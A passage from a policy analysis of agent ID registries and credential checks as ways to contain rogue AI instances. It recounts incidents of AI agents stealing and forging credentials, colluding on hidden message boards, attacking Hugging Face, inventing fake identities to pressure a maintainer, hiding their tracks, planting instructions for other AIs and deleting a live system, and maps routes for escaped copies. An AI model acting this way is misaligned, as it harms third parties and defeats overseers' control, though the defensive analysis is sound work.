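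A mandate wouldn't solve all four problems. The pedestrian still has no chance to check anything, although registration might help them find someone to sue. A duty to check customers' credentials also wouldn't stop an agent that breaks into a computer, because it doesn't ask the owner for permission. For example, Spain's data protection agency recently received its first report of a personal data breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent, which Biometric Update says got in by looking for weaknesses.

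The duty to check also assumes that a business knows when it is dealing with an agent. Arbel and colleagues say that people buying things for themselves would face no new identity checks. But a rogue agent could claim to be human, and the duty would be easy to evade if businesses accepted that claim. Businesses could instead ask everyone to prove that they are human, but then ordinary customers would face new checks after all.

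This matters less where businesses already identify every customer. A bank knows who opened an account even if it can't tell who is using it. A law could require cloud companies to identify customers who order large amounts of computing power. For small purchases, mandatory agent checks would probably inconvenience many people and catch few rogue agents.

### Who could be locked out?

Stricter checks would also give more power to whoever decides which IDs count. Someone who runs an open model at home could publish a key on their own website, but a shop might accept only keys from a few well-known companies and refuse that person's agent, even if it had never caused trouble.

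Large platforms may have other reasons to refuse an agent. A marketplace with its own shopping assistant could shut out a rival assistant and say it was protecting customers. If many websites left the decision to the same traffic company or card network, one refusal could shut an agent out of much of the web. A government list of trusted agents could have a similar effect if services distrusted any agent not on it. Estonia's limit of one agent per person shows that even a voluntary scheme can restrict people's choices.

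A free, automatic issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt would help people who run their own agents, but it would check applicants less thoroughly. It couldn't detect whether an applicant had already enrolled 1,000 times, and the placeholder identities on ERC-8004 suggest that such a registry could fill up quickly. A shop could use a free credential to recognise an agent it had dealt with before, but the police might not be able to use it to find the agent's owner.

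Having more than one issuer would protect people from being unfairly excluded by a single company or government, because they could apply to another issuer. But scammers could do the same, and issuers competing on price and speed would be tempted to ask fewer questions. Shops could stop accepting credentials from careless issuers, but few shops have time to investigate issuers themselves. Most would probably copy a list from a bank, a browser maker or a traffic company, and whoever kept that list would then hold much of the power that competition was supposed to spread out. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make that power harder to abuse, but could slow the removal of a bad issuer.

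An issuer could keep more of the scrutiny by checking each operator once and then issuing credentials for their agents for free. This would be fairly cheap in a country like Estonia, where residents already have digital ID. The check would exclude people without recognised documents. An identity thief who passed it could also enrol many agents in the victim's name, so the issuer would still need to limit the number of agents per person.

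Services could also save the stricter check for payments. A travel site might accept a free credential from an agent comparing flights, and ask for a verified operator only when the agent tries to pay. The owner's bank has probably already checked the owner's identity, so it could issue the stronger credential.

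## Which rogue instances would be cut off, and from what?

Suppose banks, cloud companies and many websites did check agent IDs, and nobody had stolen a credential or obtained one by fraud. The checks would still have very different effects on the freight company's hijacked instance 17, an escaped copy of instance 42 and a scammer's unregistered agent.

Checks isolate an instance if they leave it with no source for something it needs. They slow it down if it can still get that thing, but only later, at a higher price or in smaller amounts. They support attribution if they let somebody find out who is responsible for the instance, even if it carries on as before.

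### The hijacked instance keeps its access

Instance 17 still has its key, so every service that checks will let it in until someone notices its conduct and withdraws its credential. Until then, only the limits in its delegation token restrict what it can do. The registry does help with attribution, since a bank that sees an odd payment knows at once to call the freight company.

Even companies that study AI closely can take a while to notice what their instances have done. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found when the company reviewed transcripts of its own tests, in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems. A registry would have listed these instances as legitimate, because Anthropic was running them on purpose.

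Outsiders may hear about such behaviour late or never. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) covered another case of agents acting against their developer's intentions, and noted how much of this can happen without outsiders knowing. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the report behind the story, said the company should have disclosed the incident immediately.

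Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders might detect AI systems that operate beyond human control. They consider agents that an institution has legitimately deployed the more urgent problem, because these agents can cause trouble with abilities they already have. They describe a case from December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS), assigned a routine bug, decided to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. An ID check would not have prevented this, because the agent already had the access it needed and did not have to request anything from an outsider.

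The experts thought an agent's output gave the best clues. An agent might do far more than its task requires, or use very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose. A bank or supplier could sometimes spot this without seeing inside the freight company. But Bollinger and colleagues also found that people review an agent's work less critically once it has proved useful, so they may check the instances with the best records least carefully.

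### The escaped copy fails the challenge

The escaped copy of instance 42 doesn't have the original's private key, so it fails the challenge at every service that checks. This is the best case for a registry, because those services refuse the copy even if nobody, including the freight company, has noticed the escape.

Attribution is much weaker here because the copy has no ID to look up. Bollinger and colleagues expect that investigators can at first trace an escaped agent through the company that built it and the place where it was running. Tracing gets harder as the agent acquires its own machines and accounts.

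METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described the threat of rogue replication in 2024. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, a self-replicating system would have to make money, acquire computing power, install and maintain copies of itself on new machines, and adapt to obstacles such as new security measures. Making money and acquiring computing power usually involve somebody who could refuse to deal with the system, while the other tasks depend mostly on its own skill.

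*The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that copies that evade detection or earn money more efficiently would replace those that don't. Patchy checks could therefore remove clumsy copies and leave the capable ones with less competition.

Later work suggests that an agent might not need to take its model's weights. Bollinger and colleagues describe an agent that buys model outputs from one or more commercial AI providers, which currently accept customers under pseudonyms. This agent can move easily because it only needs to take its instructions, its memory and some ordinary software. But it stops working if those providers refuse to serve it, whereas a copy with its own weights can run anywhere with suitable hardware.

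*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that an agent acting on its own initiative faces barriers that a person who deliberately deploys one does not. These barriers may not last, because each generation of models brings self-replication closer to being possible on cheap, widely available hardware. When Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026, nobody had confirmed a real case of an AI escaping human control in the way they describe.

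### The unregistered agent has an owner

Services that check agent IDs would also refuse the scammer's agent if it applied on its own. But the scammer can open a bank account, rent a server and log in to websites for the agent. Those services then see a human customer, so they don't ask for the agent's ID.

Stepping in for an agent takes its owner little time. *AgentBay* (2025) presents a system in which a person can take over from an agent partway through a task. People needed an average of 15 to 20 seconds to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. At 20 seconds each, 1,000 CAPTCHAs would take about five and a half hours. The time needed would be a serious burden for someone running thousands of agents, but not for someone running one.

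Checks therefore slow down unregistered deployments without isolating them. Because the registry has no record of the agent, it can be traced to its owner only through a bank account or server contract, and only if the bank or server company has properly identified its customer.

The owner may also start an agent and walk away. The agent would then resemble an escaped copy, except that it might start with money. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), most rogue AIs begin this way, with some cryptocurrency and an instruction to earn more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that one person releasing a capable agent without safeguards would be enough to cause a loss of control.

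### What a rogue instance has to obtain

An escaped copy or abandoned agent needs several things from the outside world, and different organisations control each of them.

| Need | Who could refuse | What could replace it | Likely effect of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Cloud companies and companies that sell access to models | Seized machines, a helper's hardware, decentralised networks | Isolation if it needs scarce hardware or a provider's model; otherwise slower growth |
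| Money | Banks, card networks and cryptocurrency exchanges | Cryptocurrency that never passes through an exchange, a helper's account | Slower and more expensive payments |
| Accounts | Websites and app providers | Posing as a human | Little, unless the service can recognise people |
| Communication | Telephone companies, email providers and social networks | Services that don't check | Little |
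| Human help | Job sites, payment companies and the workers themselves | People who don't know or don't care | Fewer and more expensive helpers |
| Other agents | Registered agents and their operators | Other unregistered agents | Isolation from registered agents only |

#### Computing power

Cloud companies could do the most to contain an escaped copy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that they verify customers who order large amounts of computing power, log what those customers use and report suspicious activity. The companies would also have to refuse unverified users any computing power above a set threshold. The US Commerce Department has proposed a narrower rule that would require cloud companies to vet foreign users.

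Threshold rules are aimed mainly at people training large models, and running a finished model takes far less hardware. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), it is very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster of computers. An escaped copy might stay below the threshold and never be checked. Requiring an agent ID for every rental would close that gap, but only if the cloud company could tell that the customer was an agent.

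Some computing networks have no central company that could refuse customers. *Ratio1* (2025), a paper from one such project, points out that AWS suspends accounts for hosting illegal content or launching attacks, while it is unclear what other decentralised networks do. Ratio1 verifies the identities of the people who supply its machines and can remove them. These checks protect customers from bad suppliers but wouldn't by themselves stop a rogue agent from becoming a customer.

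A copy that breaks into other people's computers doesn't need a supplier. According to the title of an October 2026 Anthropic report, which Blycha and colleagues cite, AI models may be capable of replicating without access to a data centre. If ordinary computers are enough, checks at cloud companies would limit how many copies can run and how fast, but wouldn't stop replication.

Stopping it at that stage could be extremely disruptive, whereas refusing a rental harms nobody else. *The Closing Window* mentions a study by the research organisation RAND that explored shutting down the global internet or using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground.

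Cloud companies may not want to refuse service, though. In Ånestrand's scenario, governments order very thorough customer checks, and the providers object because they earn a lot from rogue AIs. One provider, or one of its employees, notices an AI among its customers and sells copies of the model instead of reporting it. A stricter ID check wouldn't remove an employee's temptation to profit, although the story isn't evidence of what would happen.

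#### Money

Banks can refuse customers, halt payments and freeze accounts. Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* that cryptocurrency largely removes these controls. An agent can generate its own blockchain address without applying to anyone, and no single organisation can reverse its payments or, generally, freeze its balance.

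Agents already use these systems, sometimes unexpectedly. Marino and Juels mention that researchers at Alibaba found one of their agents had opened hidden network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Another agent, Terminal of Truths, held tokens whose value rose to more than $1 million after it promoted them. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a rogue AI could also copy North Korea, which has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft.

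Some controls still apply where cryptocurrency meets the ordinary economy. Exchanges that swap it for pounds or dollars often have to identify their customers. Companies that issue stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a steady value, can block an address or freeze its funds. Payments on most blockchains are public, so investigators can sometimes trace them to a named person. An exchange that accepted only verified people and registered agents would make an escaped copy's money harder to spend.

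However, exchanges and stablecoin companies vary in how strictly they check, and no exchange can intervene when a seller accepts cryptocurrency directly. Marino and Juels also expect it to be hard to tell an agent's payments from a person's. They suggest that stablecoin companies could ask for evidence of human approval, such as a fingerprint or face scan, before releasing an unusual payment, though they acknowledge that an agent might trick a person into approving it.

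Strict rules at banks could make this problem worse. Hadfield and colleagues warn that restricting agents too tightly may drive them towards cryptocurrency, where there is less oversight. They propose that AI companies train their models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly allows it. This could help with an escaped copy that still follows this training, or with a careless owner's agent. It wouldn't help if somebody had retrained an open model to ignore the rule.

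#### Accounts, messages and human help

Most accounts and messages cost little, and a great many services provide them. A telephone company could require an agent ID before connecting an automated call, and a job site could require one before an agent posts work. But the escaped copy needs only one usable channel, and many services that accept people have no reason to think a user is an agent.

A human helper would be more useful to a rogue agent than almost any single account. The helper could hold money and rent machines for the agent, and pass checks that require a person to be present. Marino and Juels point out that some suppliers may not realise they are working for an AI. An agent could also offer payment through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays automatically when set conditions are met. The helper could then rely on the program for payment without having to trust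 the employer.

Evidence that agents can recruit people in ordinary life is thin. The Rogue AI Agent Tracker, an unsigned website, describes an agent called Mona that recruited and managed café workers through normal hiring channels, though the café didn't run perfectly. But Mona was part of an ordinary business, while a rogue agent would also have to hide its situation or find people willing to ignore it.

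Relying on helpers has drawbacks for the agent. They want payment, they may keep the money, and the police can question them. Someone who rents a server for an escaped copy gives investigators a person to trace, which restores part of the attribution the copy had lost. A law against knowingly assisting rogue agents, which some countries adopt in Ånestrand's scenario, would deter some helpers, but not those who don't know they are helping one.

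#### Other agents

A rogue agent is easiest to refuse when both parties are software. A registered agent can require a signature from every agent that contacts it, with little extra work and no inconvenience to people. If the freight company's suppliers all used registered booking agents that required signatures, an escaped copy couldn't negotiate with any of them.

An unregistered rogue instance could still deal with other unregistered agents or write to a supplier's human staff. How isolated it would be depends on whether registered agents have something it can't get elsewhere. An escaped copy that needs a rare chip might have to go through a seller's registered agent, but one that needs code reviewed could use any open model.

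### How much do a few gaps matter?

Most suppliers could check and the escaped copy might still find one that doesn't. Suppose *n* suppliers offer the same thing, each has a chance *q* of not checking, and they decide independently. The chance that all of them check is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one accepts the copy is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Nobody has measured *q*, so these figures are only illustrative. If *q* is 5%, the chance that at least one supplier would serve a rogue instance is about 14% with 3 suppliers and 92% with 50. Cutting *q* to 1% still leaves a chance of about 39% with 50 suppliers. Keeping the chance below 10% would require a *q* of about 3.5% with 3 suppliers and about 0.2% with 50.

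In practice, suppliers don't decide independently. If all 50 relied on the same list of accepted credentials, and that list had a 5% chance of a gap, the copy's chance of getting access to at least one supplier would be 5% instead of 92%. But a single gap would give it access to all 50. With five separate lists, each covering ten suppliers, the chance of access to at least one supplier would be about 23%.

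Some suppliers may deliberately accept customers whom everyone else has refused. If one of them advertised this, the formula would be irrelevant, because the copy would only need to find that supplier. Laws and pressure from banks can make such a business risky, but a supplier in a country without those laws may not be deterred.

Finding one willing provider also doesn't guarantee the copy unlimited service. If only one small cloud company accepts the copy, it may get ten machines instead of the 10,000 it tried to rent, and at a high price. The other 49 companies' refusals would then have slowed the copy considerably without isolating it.

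The copy is easier to cut off if it needs several things at once. Suppose it needs both a cloud account, from any of 50 suppliers, and a particular kind of payment account that only three companies provide. With *q* at 5% for every company, its chance of getting both is about 13%, mainly because so few companies provide the payment account. If the cloud company takes cryptocurrency, the copy doesn't need the payment account and its chance returns to 92%.

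Refusal therefore works best where suppliers are few and what they sell has no substitute. Access to the most capable models is probably the strongest candidate. Bollinger and colleagues note that an agent using such a model has to send every step of its reasoning through one of a small number of cloud providers. Email accounts are among the weakest candidates. Computing power is also a weaker candidate when the agent runs on an open model, since anyone with the weights can choose among many more machines.

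### Telling agents from people

An escaped copy could avoid all of these refusals by claiming to be a human customer, so a website that serves both people and agents also has to ask people for some evidence that they are human.

For two decades, that evidence was often a CAPTCHA. In *Explaining CAPTCHA*, Rijo (2026) describes the idea as economic. The task had to be easy for a person but expensive to automate, so that registering thousands of accounts would cost a lot of money. Rijo reports that software now passes these tests faster than people do.

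Test results from 2026 vary by model. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (March 2026) found that GPT-5.4 solved 56.8% of a varied set of CAPTCHAs and Gemini 3 Flash Preview solved 59.9%. A smaller open model solved 39.3% before special training and 84.2% after it. A specialised model may therefore be better at passing CAPTCHAs than a more powerful general one.

By September, the strongest models were doing better on at least some puzzles. A video from an OpenAI researcher showed GPT-6 Astra clearing all 48 levels of the game *I'm Not a Robot* without a mistake, according to unwire.hk's *CAPTCHA 驗證機制面臨過時危機 OpenAI GPT-6 Astra 零失誤全通 48 關人機測試* (2026). The levels include parking a simulated self-driving car and playing chess. But the game is a parody of CAPTCHAs that no website relies on for protection, and the video came from the model's developer.

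The same month, Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, pointed to an Anthropic security document with the opposite result. One of the company's most powerful Claude models had to pick the shape that didn't match the others, but it went over the images so many times that the test expired.

An unreliable CAPTCHA solver can still get through if it can retry. A model that passes 57% of the time would have about a 92% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, if the attempts were independent. A puzzle that it always fails would still stop it. Websites can limit the number of attempts, but people fail CAPTCHAs too, so strict limits would also lock out customers.

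The next defence is to watch how visitors behave. unwire.hk expects websites to rely more on mouse movements and the rhythm of clicks, which it considers very hard for AI to imitate perfectly. But Shivam's *Why staying anonymous online could get much harder as AI bots multiply* cites a report from the security company Thales, which found that the usual signs of automation are becoming less reliable because traffic from AI agents looks increasingly like ordinary browsing. In 2025, roughly 40% of all web traffic came from bad or unverified bots, and only 13% came from verified, legitimate ones.

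Google has been testing a different approach, asking some people who search in Incognito mode, its browser's private setting, to sign in to show that they are human. Accounts are harder to create in bulk than puzzles are to solve. But people who had chosen private browsing lost some privacy, even though they had nothing to do with agents.

#### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential would let people prove that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government office, would check that the applicant is a real person who hasn't already enrolled, perhaps using an identity document or an eye scan. The person would then keep the credential on a phone.

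When a website asked for proof, the phone would show mathematically that it held a valid credential from that issuer, without revealing which credential it was. It would also produce a different pseudonym for each website, much like an agent's pairwise identifiers. Each person would get only one credential, so somebody who wanted 1,000 accounts on the same site would need 1,000 people to cooperate.

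Personhood credentials and agent IDs together would close much of the gap. A service could require either an agent credential or a personhood credential. An escaped copy would have neither, so every service with that rule could refuse it without guessing what it was. Ordinary programs, such as one that checks a shop's prices every morning, would need another way to get access.

The scammer could still prove that they were human and then hand the session to an agent. The credential would limit the scammer to one account per site, which would slow down a large operation but not isolate a single agent. It also wouldn't help the police much, because its purpose is to hide the person's name from the website. It wouldn't affect instance 17, because that instance already has a valid agent credential.

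The harm would fall mostly on people who have no agents. Suppose 10,000 unregistered agents and 990,000 people visit a website, and 2% of the people have no working credential. If the website required one, it would refuse all the agents, but also 19,800 people. Refugees without papers, people who have just lost their phones and people who don't trust any available issuer would be among the most likely to be refused. A website could reduce the harm by letting anyone read its pages and asking for a credential only when someone opens an account or sends money.

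Lending would remain possible even then. An issuer could require a new face scan each time, but that would annoy honest customers, and an agent's owner could still complete the scan. The scan would confirm that a person was present when the session began, but not who typed the messages after that.

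## How could a rogue instance get hold of a credential?

Once services refuse agents without credentials, a rogue agent has a strong reason to get one. It could do this in five broad ways, and each looks different to the bank checking the credential.

| Way of getting a credential | Weakness | What the bank sees |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping its own | The credential stays valid after the agent's behaviour changes | The right agent, with a correct signature |
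| Finding or stealing another's | The credential works for whoever has it | What appears to be the victim |
| Enrolling under false pretences | The issuer doesn't check applicants well enough | A properly issued credential in a false name |
| Acting through a registered agent or a person | The holder carries out somebody else's wishes | A genuine customer |
| Corrupting an issuer | An attacker controls the issuer's key or software | A correctly signed credential that nobody approved |

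### Misusing a credential it already has

The freight company's hijacked instance 17 already has a credential, so it doesn't need to steal one. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also began by misusing ordinary access their operator had given them.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards and put the agents in an environment meant to have no direct internet access. Some tasks were impossible, and many agents looked for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, shared an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

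The first such board dated from May. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential for an internal software store so that they could install packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used this credential to leave notes for one another in the store, without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July, after agents had taken control of the store. Within days, agents had built a new board there, which Wijk and colleagues say took only the permissions needed to install packages.

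The usual remedy is to give each agent its own credential, with only the rights its task requires. But an agent needs some rights to be useful, and here the right to install software was enough to start a conspiracy. The operator therefore also has to monitor how agents use their credentials.

### Finding and stealing credentials

On 10 July, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. After confirming that the accounts had write access to the platform, it posted the credentials on the message board for other agents to use.

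Sharing made each discovery much more valuable. Suppose each of 1,200 agents had a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming across a working credential. A single agent would almost certainly find nothing, but there would be about a 70% chance that at least one agent found a credential, which it could then share with the rest.

Over the next three days, agents combined exposed credentials with software flaws to enter Hugging Face's internal systems. There they collected credentials for its cloud accounts, code, private network and messaging platform. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

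Some of the stolen credentials had far more rights than they needed. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, which draws on Hugging Face's timeline, describes a storage program that could start other programs anywhere in its group of servers, a right the agents used to take full control of servers. Another credential gave administrator rights across several groups, and a single stored record contained 136 keys. Once inside, the agents rarely needed another software flaw, because Hugging Face's systems accepted the credentials they had collected.

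Narrower rights limited some of the damage. OpenAI describes an agent that obtained a server's temporary credentials and could read information about that server, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Agents also used a stolen credential to propose a change to Hugging Face's code, but the change never reached its live systems.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used exposed credentials to access four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and stage files, and another to store data. They only read from the remaining two, and didn't use those in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that agents had accessed a few accounts during other evaluations.

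People can also steal credentials with AI's help, and Google has reported one such case. A registry has to withstand theft by people as well as by rogue agents, because a stolen credential works equally well for a criminal's agent and for one that nobody controls.

The most direct remedy is to make having a credential insufficient to use it. If each of the 14 users' credentials had required a signature from a key on that user's device, finding them in a dataset would have been useless. Storing the keys in a security chip protects them better, but an attacker who controls the machine may still be able to use them, so the credential still needs narrow rights.

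Limiting a credential to one service also helps. A token for a storage service, for example, should be useless at a bank. But neither limit gives much protection if an operator leaves a powerful credential where agents can use it, as happened on OpenAI's systems on 19 July. Agents there used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring.

### Would an agent registry have changed the attack?

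A registry might have identified OpenAI sooner. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company said it didn't know which model was behind it. Hugging Face couldn't tell whether somebody had bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used an open one.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal systems. Staff investigating it the following day found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

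If the agents had presented their own IDs, Hugging Face could have looked up their operator as soon as it noticed the attack. That might have saved up to a week. It could also have given OpenAI a reason to stop the agents before they attacked its own systems on 19 July.

However, nothing would have required the agents to present their IDs. Hugging Face's service accepted bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, so it didn't check who was using the 14 credentials. Its records could have pointed to the 14 users instead of OpenAI. Later in the attack, some requests came from Hugging Face's own servers, which its other systems trusted.

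Hugging Face could have closed this gap only by requiring everyone, including people and ordinary programs, to prove they held a private key. If it had required this proof only from agents, a rogue agent could have posed as a user's script. Requiring it from everyone would have made the 14 exposed credentials useless even without an agent registry, though the agents might then have tried to open their own accounts.

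OpenAI also had earlier chances to stop the agents, and it didn't need a registry to identify them because it knew they were its own. An internal team saw message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious traffic to the cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the store as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The incident response staff didn't grasp what the messages meant.

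OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI is judging its own system in hindsight, and alerts help only if staff act on them. Even so, such monitoring could have prevented the attack, while a registry would mainly have helped investigators afterwards.

### Passing an enrolment check

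An agent that can't find a credential may try to enrol for one. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that tests the skills an agent would need to copy itself and keep running. The best of the five models AISI tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts in 15 of the groups. On the hardest version of each task alone, it reached that level in nine groups.

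The models could rent machines from cloud companies, but they struggled to pass identity checks at banks and similar companies. This suggested that enrolment checks could be a barrier, at least against the models of early 2025.

The barrier may have weakened quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models' success rates on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests included simple versions of passing identity checks and buying computing power. AISI cautioned that a real-world agent would have to complete several such steps in a row undetected, which models did not yet seem able to do. The models in the 2026 incidents are newer and more capable than those AISI tested.

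In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* described agents that had invented identities outside any simulation. AISI had run cybersecurity challenges 122 times with several models. The models had internet access, and the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity were off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

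In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

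This was a small Sybil attack, since one agent tried to look like several independent people. It shows that agents will sometimes invent identities without anyone telling them to. It is weaker evidence about whether they could pass a serious check, because people can open GitHub accounts without identity documents. AISI warns that it saw only a few such events, under unusual conditions, and that it isn't certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. Some of the challenges also had faulty instructions that led agents to believe there was no permitted way to succeed.

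A registry could require applicants to appear in person. An AI can't attend an appointment, so it would have to recruit somebody to go in its place. If each helper cost £200, enrolling 1,000 false operators would cost £200,000, and any of them might talk to the police. Video checks would be cheaper for honest applicants, but they would offer less protection as AI-generated faces and voices improve.

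In-person checks also burden honest people, especially those who live far from an office or run a single agent as a hobby. A registry might reserve them for credentials that allow large payments or access to a lot of computing power.

An issuer can check a company's application against official records. It should contact the company using details from those records, because a scammer can put their own telephone number on the application. This would catch somebody who falsely claims to represent the freight company, but not a scammer who sets up a real company for the purpose, since that company would appear in the records too. The issuer would also need to verify the company's owners and limit how many agents a new company can enrol.

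None of these checks helps if the system admits newcomers automatically. During the Hugging Face attack, agents used a stolen key to enrol an outside machine in the company's private network. The key alone was enough to admit the machine. A registry should therefore protect any key that can enrol new agents more carefully than the agents' own keys.

### Acting through somebody else

A rogue agent may not need a credential if it can act through someone else's system. In the Hugging Face attack, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and used it as a base. The services they then contacted received requests from the customer's machine. Modal says the attack didn't compromise its own platform. The agents also sent requests through public websites that take screenshots or test web traffic.

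The agents in AISI's tests tried to use people and other AI systems in the same way. One sent messages and files to real people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run malicious code. It also planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to find them. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

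If such an attempt succeeded against a registered agent, the bank would see a valid signature, even though the agent's operator had never meant to let anyone else use it. The freight company could reduce this risk by restricting who may give its agents instructions and by requiring a person to approve unusual payments. A record of who asked the agent to act, like the one in MAGIQ, would help investigators trace the request.

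Agents can also share credentials with each other. One agent in AISI's tests left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Closing the first agent's session wouldn't have stopped this, because its accounts were still open.

An operator might lend an ID deliberately, for money or as a favour. Legal liability should be most useful here, because investigators can trace the credential straight to the lender. Suppose a rogue agent offers somebody £1,000 to use their ID. If the lender has a one in two chance of getting caught, a penalty of more than £2,000 would make the deal a losing one on average. With a one in ten chance, the penalty would have to exceed £10,000. But a large fine may not deter somebody with no money.

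The lender could also claim that somebody had stolen the credential, which might well be true, as it was for the 14 Hugging Face users. The law could hold operators responsible for what agents do under their IDs until they report a theft, and excuse those who took reasonable care and reported it promptly. Keeping the key in a chip it can't leave would make false claims of theft less convincing, because such a key is hard to steal. The operator could still claim, sometimes truthfully, that an attacker had taken over the machine.

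Strict liability would give operators a strong reason to protect their credentials, but it could deter careful hobbyists who can't afford to pay for the damage from a hijacking. Liability only for carelessness would be fairer to them, but it would lead to more disputes about what counts as careless, particularly while agents keep behaving in ways their operators didn't expect.

Knowing who operates an agent doesn't settle what that operator is liable for. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the attack to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet after an experiment went wrong. OpenAI says it didn't intend the agents' actions. A law that punished only people who knowingly lent an ID wouldn't cover operators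 whose agents misused one without their knowledge.

### Corrupting an issuer

The most powerful credential a rogue agent could obtain is an issuer's signing key, because the agent could use it to create as many credentials as it liked. In the July incident, agents did this on a smaller scale with the systems that issued access tokens inside OpenAI and Hugging Face.

On 26 June, OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in how the internal software store renewed access tokens. They submitted a forged token and received a genuine one with administrator rights. OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July and blocked that flaw, but on 13 July agents used another flaw to steal the store's signing key. They then forged administrator tokens, which the store accepted.

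The stolen key remained a danger after those agents had finished with it. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found key material and forging tools that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to create a new administrator token. They could create new credentials at any time, so they didn't need to keep hidden software running in the store.

Agents also took a signing key from Hugging Face and used a forged token to download a private file. As trackr.live points out, an issuer has no record of tokens that someone else creates with its key. Limiting each token to one service doesn't stop a forger, who can name any service in the token.

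An agent registry could keep its signing key in hardware, but an attacker who controlled the registry's software could still sign credentials with it. trackr.live suggests placing a separate program in front of the key. Before allowing a signature, the program would check what the credential is for and how long it would last. It would also limit the number of signatures and keep its own record of them. An attacker would have to defeat this program as well as the software that requests credentials.

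The registry could require two independent systems or members of staff to approve powerful credentials, such as those that let an agent enrol others or move very large sums. This would slow enrolment, but few agents need such credentials. Requiring several copies of the registry to agree on each operation, as Laws and colleagues suggested for SAGA's Provider, would offer stronger protection but require far more resources.

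The bank can also help by checking that the registry has a record of issuing the exact credential presented. A forged credential should fail this check. If the bank checks only a list of withdrawn credentials, the forgery will pass, because nobody knows it exists and so nobody has withdrawn it.

This second check works only while the attacker can't change the registry's records. When OpenAI's staff cleaned up the software store on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Those accounts were real entries in the store's records, so a lookup would have shown them as valid. A registry would therefore need to separate the power to add entries from the power to sign credentials, and have somebody outside its systems compare new entries with the applications it had approved.

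## How quickly can a credential be withdrawn?

If the freight company finds out that someone has hijacked instance 17, it can ask the registry to revoke the instance's credential. But revocation doesn't change the certificate, and its signature still verifies, so every bank, cloud company and supplier that might deal with instance 17 has to find out that the credential is no longer valid.

Access tokens have the same weakness. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that once Microsoft's identity service has issued a self-contained token, the service that receives it normally verifies the signature and expiry date locally, without checking with Microsoft whether anything has changed.

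### Four ways to end a credential

A registry can publish a list of revoked credentials, answer queries about whether a particular credential is still valid, let credentials expire quickly, or notify the services that accept a credential when it is revoked.

| Method | Delay after revocation | Load on the registry | If a service can't reach the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published list | Until the service downloads a new list | One download per service for each update | It relies on its old list until that becomes too old to trust |
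| Live status query | Almost none, unless the service reuses old answers | One query for every check | It must accept everyone or refuse everyone |
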